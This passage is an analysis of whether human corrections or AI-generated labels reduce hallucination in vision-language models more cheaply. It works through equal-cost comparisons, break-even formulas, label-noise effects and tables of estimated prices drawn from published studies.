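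The price of human labor has not fallen similarly, so the price gap has probably widened since 2023. At GPT-5.1's launch price, the $0.30 spent on one human comparison would pay for the twelve ratings and about 29,000 tokens of reasoning.

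## What the same budget buys from people and from models

No published study appears to compare human corrections with AI labels for visual hallucination at equal cost. Researchers who trained on both kinds of data used the same number of examples or the same prompts for each, although a human correction probably costs over 20 times as much as an AI label. An equal-cost comparison therefore has to combine published results with estimated prices. Under mid-range estimates, using an open model to check claims removes more hallucination than human corrections do for the same money. Human corrections fare better when compared with GPT-4V's ratings of whole responses.

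### Equal-cost experiments with text

The closest experiment covers only text. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (*Human or Synthetic?*, 2026) spent budgets of $100 to $1,000 on either human or synthetic preference pairs, then trained three open language models on the pairs each budget bought. They put the price of a human pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair, with both responses written by one open model and judged by another, cost one to two cents.

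On helpfulness, synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every shared budget. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which the models stopped improving. Human data cost far more but continued to improve the models. With $13,000 of human pairs, two of the three models beat their best synthetic result on helpfulness, though none did on summarization.

The $1.30 per pair is an estimate from another project's wage bill. Sun and colleagues paid $0.30 per comparison, and at that price $1,000 would buy about 3,300 human pairs instead of 769. Even 3,300 pairs might be too few to improve a model. On summarization, Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of its comparisons with reference answers before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, 31% after 3,000 and 52% after 10,000. But these human labels were rankings, and a model may learn much more from a segment correction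 than from a ranking.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech, offers a better design to copy. The researchers trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. People and GPT-5.2 answered the same two questions about each comment, and several people labeled a separate test set. Each training run was repeated with ten random seeds. The researchers paid $316 for 3,800 human labels and under $30 for 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, and the GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier for three of four base models. Results were mostly close when they used 3,800 labels from each source, so quantity accounted for much of the AI labels' advantage.

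A fair test for visual hallucination could likewise pair a comparison at equal numbers with one at equal cost.

### Reduction per dollar and the break-even condition

Reduction per dollar is the fall in hallucination rate divided by the cost of the labels. Suppose a human correction removes *ρ_h* points and costs *c_h*, while an AI label removes *ρ_a* points and costs *c_a*. People give more for the money when

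$$\frac{\rho_h}{c_h} > \frac{\rho_a}{c_a}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad \frac{\rho_h}{\rho_a} > \frac{c_h}{c_a}$$

If a human correction costs 20 times as much as an AI label, it has to remove more than 20 times as much hallucination to be better value. The middle estimates are $0.83 per human correction, $0.036 per instruction for RLAIF-V, which uses an open model to check claims, and $0.033 per instruction for GPT-4V's ratings at 2023 prices.

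| Comparison | Human advantage per example | Price ratio | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking, same prompts | 26.0 ÷ 44.4 = 0.6 | 23 | AI |
| GPT-4V ratings, 5,000 examples each | 0.60 ÷ 0.25 = 2.4 | 25 | AI |
| Claim checking, published totals | 6.9 ÷ 1.4 = 4.9 | 23 | AI |
| GPT-4V ratings, published totals | 6.9 ÷ 0.08 = 82 | 25 | People |

The only result that favors human annotators is also the least trustworthy, because it averages over all 82,400 VLFeedback instructions. Using 5,000 instructions raised the MMHal-Bench grade as much as using 80,000 did, so a sensible buyer would have bought only 5,000, for about $165.

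That plateau also shows a weakness in the break-even condition, which treats every label as equally useful. If *R*(*n*) is the total reduction from *n* labels, people win at a budget *B* when

$$R_h(B/c_h) > R_a(B/c_a)$$

Human corrections can be a better purchase than cheaper AI ratings once adding more ratings stops improving the model. The gain from GPT-4V's ratings stayed at about 0.25, while 5,000 human corrections, worth about $4,200, raised the grade by 0.60. If early corrections help at least as much as later ones, about 2,100 of them, costing $1,700 or less, would match the gain from GPT-4V's ratings on this test.

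### What $400 and $1,500 buy

Most published results give only the total reduction for a whole dataset, so the effect of a smaller or larger set is uncertain. The range narrows if we assume that extra labels never do harm and that later labels help no more than earlier ones. For example, the 1,400 corrections in *RLHF-V* removed 9.6 points on MHumanEval, so under these assumptions 480 corrections would remove between 3.3 points (a proportional share) and the full 9.6.

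| Labels | $400 buys | Points removed | $1,500 buys | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | 480 | 3.3 to 9.6 | 1,800 | 9.6 to 12.3 |
| Claim checking by an open model | 11,100 instructions | 15.7 to 22.6 | 41,700 instructions | At least 22.6 |
| GPT-4V ratings | 12,100 instructions | 1.0 to 6.9 | 45,500 instructions | 3.8 to 6.9 |

Whether people or models give better results for the same money depends on the type of AI label. AI claim checking beats human corrections at both $400 and $1,500, even under the assumptions most favorable to corrections and least favorable to AI labels. Human corrections beat GPT-4V's ratings at $1,500, but at $400 either could be better.

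These ranges leave out a lot of uncertainty. The three datasets were used to train different base models, and each measured reduction has a sampling margin of about 11 points. The first assumption can also fail, as it did when small amounts of human data made Qwen-2.5-7B worse at summarization.

The cost gap looks much smaller when whole projects are compared. At $0.83 each, the original 1,400 human corrections cost about $1,170. Yu and colleagues used 432 GPU-hours to collect data for their 7-billion-parameter model and train it, which comes to about $650 at $1.50 per GPU-hour. The human set cost less than twice as much as the whole AI run, although each correction cost 23 times as much as an AI-labeled instruction. At $2.75 per GPU-hour, the two projects would have cost about the same. The AI project reduced hallucination more for the money, but a team with the budget for either project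 could probably have chosen the other instead.

### Assumptions that change the answer

The price of human annotation is the least certain input. Recent projects suggest that simple comparisons still cost about what they did in 2023. *LPOI* (2025) paid annotators $0.25 per question to choose the response with less hallucination. For text, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each preference pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took between ten seconds and five minutes of work.

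Much lower prices are possible. *DreamRealm* (2026) paid professional annotation companies 0.0568 yuan, or about $0.008, for each decision on whether an image supported a response. Each annotator made 500 decisions an hour, so the service cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute correction would cost $0.34.

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows the points removed for $1,500.

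| Changed assumption | Human corrections | Claim checking | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 to 12.3 | At least 22.6 | AI |
| A correction costs $2.67 | 3.9 to 9.6 | At least 22.6 | AI |
| A correction costs $0.34 | 9.6 to 30 | At least 22.6 | Unclear |
| A GPU-hour costs $3 | 9.6 to 12.3 | At least 22.6 | AI |
| Each side first spends $1,000 on preparation | 4.1 to 9.6 | 19.6 to 22.6 | AI |
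| GPT-4V checks the claims at its 2023 price | 9.6 to 12.3 | 6.5 to 22.6 | Unclear |
| Only 39% of the AI gain remains at equal object coverage | 9.6 to 12.3 | At least 8.8 | Unclear |

Lower annotator pay could make human corrections cheaper than AI feedback only if the benefit of each additional correction declined slowly. Even if it didn't decline at all, each correction would have to cost less than $0.17, or about a minute's work at $10 an hour, to reduce hallucination by 22.6 points as cheaply as RLAIF-V did.

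At GPT-4V's 2023 price, human corrections might have been the better buy. Checking forty claims for one instruction cost about $0.33, so a correction cost only 2.6 times as much, which is less than the 4.9-fold advantage per example that corrections had in the published totals. At GPT-5.1's launch price, a correction costs about 20 times as much as the claim checks, so the better buy may have changed.

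The 39% comes from Lee's coverage test. Applying it only to AI feedback puts AI feedback at a disadvantage in the comparison, because human corrections also seem to reduce coverage, though by an unknown amount.

Engineering time can also cost more than the labels. If an engineer's week on the labeling pipeline costs $2,000, a $1,500 budget buys no AI labels. Released code makes this less likely for established methods. People could also accept or reject responses instead of correcting them. At $4 an hour and 30 seconds per response, this would cost about $0.07 per pair of responses, close to the upper estimate for RLAIF-V. Such labels could cover the trained model's own responses, but I know of no test of them at this price.

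### How label errors shrink a dataset

Wrong labels make a dataset less useful than its size suggests. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied preference pairs in which each label has the same chance *e* of pointing the wrong way. For a version of DPO adjusted to a known error rate, they showed that the number of pairs needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2*e*)². Turned around, this gives the number of clean labels that *n* noisy ones are worth:

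$$n_{\text{useful}} \approx n\,(1-2e)^2$$

The term 1 − 2*e* is the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, because wrong labels cancel out some of the right ones. It is squared because the error in what a model learns shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels.

| Labels | Share right | (1 − 2*e*)² | 10,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim checking by LLaVA-NeXT | 96.7% | 0.87 | 8,700 |
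| Whole-response scoring by an open model | 66.7% | 0.11 | 1,100 |
| LLaVA-RLHF crowdworkers | About 81% | 0.38 | 3,800 |

In the first two rows, accuracy means agreement with people, which is a generous measure. The two rows differ by a factor of almost eight, which fits the finding that whole-response scores barely reduced hallucination. The crowdworkers' accuracy is estimated from their 69% consistency.

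The formula predicts how a labeler with a different error rate would do. Applying it to the budget estimates above would count wrong labels twice, since the measured reductions already include their effects. It also suits rankings better than corrections. An annotator who misses one of three errors still produces a text that is better than the original, so the pair still ranks the better text first, but the model learns less from it.

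Chowdhury and colleagues proved the result for simplified models, but wrong labels did similar damage in their experiments. They flipped 40% of the labels on 10,000 pairs of movie reviews, which by the formula leaves the equivalent of 400 clean pairs. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO had an average reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 on clean labels. The adjusted version still reached 0.99 with the flipped labels, so this task evidently didn't need many pairs.

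### Why systematic errors do not average out

Suppose a labeler gets 5% of 1,000 pairs wrong, and 50 of the pairs are about clocks. If the errors are random, two or three clock pairs are wrong and the other 47 or so outweigh them. If the labeler misreads every clock and makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is still 95%, but all 50 clock pairs are wrong. Buying ten times as many labels then adds 450 more wrong clock pairs and reinforces the model's mistake.

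Hakimi and colleagues found that all four of their AI labeling setups marked too many comments about border control as hostile, exceeding the human rate by 45 to 63 percentage points. Changing the model or the prompt didn't fix this. There were too few of these comments to noticeably affect overall scores, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the problem.

Better training methods only partly protect against wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated label errors that depend on the features of a pair. Its method, which gives suspicious labels less weight, did best when those features had a skewed distribution. But when 40% of the labels were wrong, no method recovered the right direction. Flipped labels on close calls were also impossible to undo, and many hallucinations involve close calls, such as whether a blurry shape is a handbag.

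People make systematic errors too, especially if they all follow the same flawed instructions. Their labels are still useful for catching a labeler model's errors, provided the two sets of errors have different causes.

### Paying again for each new model

Human corrections lose value when a team moves to a model that makes different mistakes. At the middle price, collecting 1,400 new corrections for each of six successive models would cost $7,000 and take 700 hours of annotation in total. Six runs of RLAIF-V's data collection would cost about $3,500 and take 12 days on one machine with eight GPUs. The AI labels cost about half as much regardless of the number of models, and the human work they save grows with each model.

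Old corrections cost nothing to reuse, which makes new ones harder to justify. In *RLHF-V*, the relative reduction in hallucination rate from the corrections was about 40% as large for the original LLaVA as for Muffin. If old corrections generally keep 40% of their effect, a new $1,170 set adds only the remaining 60%, so each extra point of reduction costs two thirds more than it did the first time. The 40% is a rough estimate because it comes from one pair of models.

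### Where people are worth the price

The case for human labels is strongest when the labeler model does little better than guess. At an error rate of 50%, (1 − 2*e*)² is zero, and no number of AI labels is enough. GPT-4o was close to this in *MM-RLHF*, where it agreed with the annotators on only 56% of pairs of short answers. If the annotators were right, 10,000 such labels would be worth about 140 clean ones. At one cent each, that is $0.69 per clean label, about three times the estimated $0.22 per pair for the project's annotators. The 56% is a rough figure, so the cost per clean label is rough too.

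In the same project, the reward model's accuracy rose from about 85% to about 90% when critiques written by people replaced its own. This is evidence that human judgment contains information the models lack.

Human corrections may also be worth paying for on specialist images, such as medical scans, if the available labeler models can't read them. A five-minute correction by a radiologist who earns $100 an hour costs $8.33, about 230 times as much as an RLAIF-V instruction. Before paying for a full set of human or AI labels, a team can have the specialist label a few hundred examples and check how often the labeler model agrees.

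People can also correct a model's mistakes instead of labeling everything themselves. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels a whole dataset, a second estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and people review the most doubtful ones until the budget runs out. With $1,500, a team could have an open model label 10,000 instructions for $360 and spend the remaining $1,140 on 3,800 human comparisons at $0.30 each.

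Human checks aren't a good way to remove random errors. If 3.3% of labels are wrong, fixing every error would make 10,000 labels worth 10,000 clean ones instead of 8,700, while $1,140 would buy over 31,000 more AI labels. The checks are more useful when they reveal that the labeler keeps getting clocks or handbags wrong. Some of them should go to randomly chosen labels, because a second model that makes the same mistakes won't flag them as doubtful.

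Splitting the money between separate human and AI datasets looks less promising. Banerjee and colleagues split $13,000 this way, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. With Llama-3.1-8B on summarization, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone.

### What researchers and developers use

Recent research on open vision-language models relies heavily on AI labels. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* used 8,000 training samples, combining existing RLAIF-V pairs with new ones built by the same method from questions about text in images. Training took about four hours on four GPUs. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) uses no outside labeler and builds preference pairs from how consistent a model's answers are with one another. This saves the cost of a stronger model but doesn't correct errors the model makes consistently.

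These are research experiments, so they don't show how developers train the models they release. Apple describes a different approach in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). It collected a large amount of preference data on text and images, trained a reward model on it, and used that model in reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness and instruction following. It used rules to score answers for mathematical and visual reasoning. Apple's human graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of a sample of the preference data, usually where the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure.

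*Skywork-Reward-V2* combines a modest amount of human work with a very large AI-labeled set, although only for text. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, roughly 100,000 in all. At the reported prices, these labels would cost between $10,000 and $70,000. Automatic methods then selected tens of millions more pairs. The team credits most of the improvement to the human-verified part, which makes up a couple of percent of the final data.
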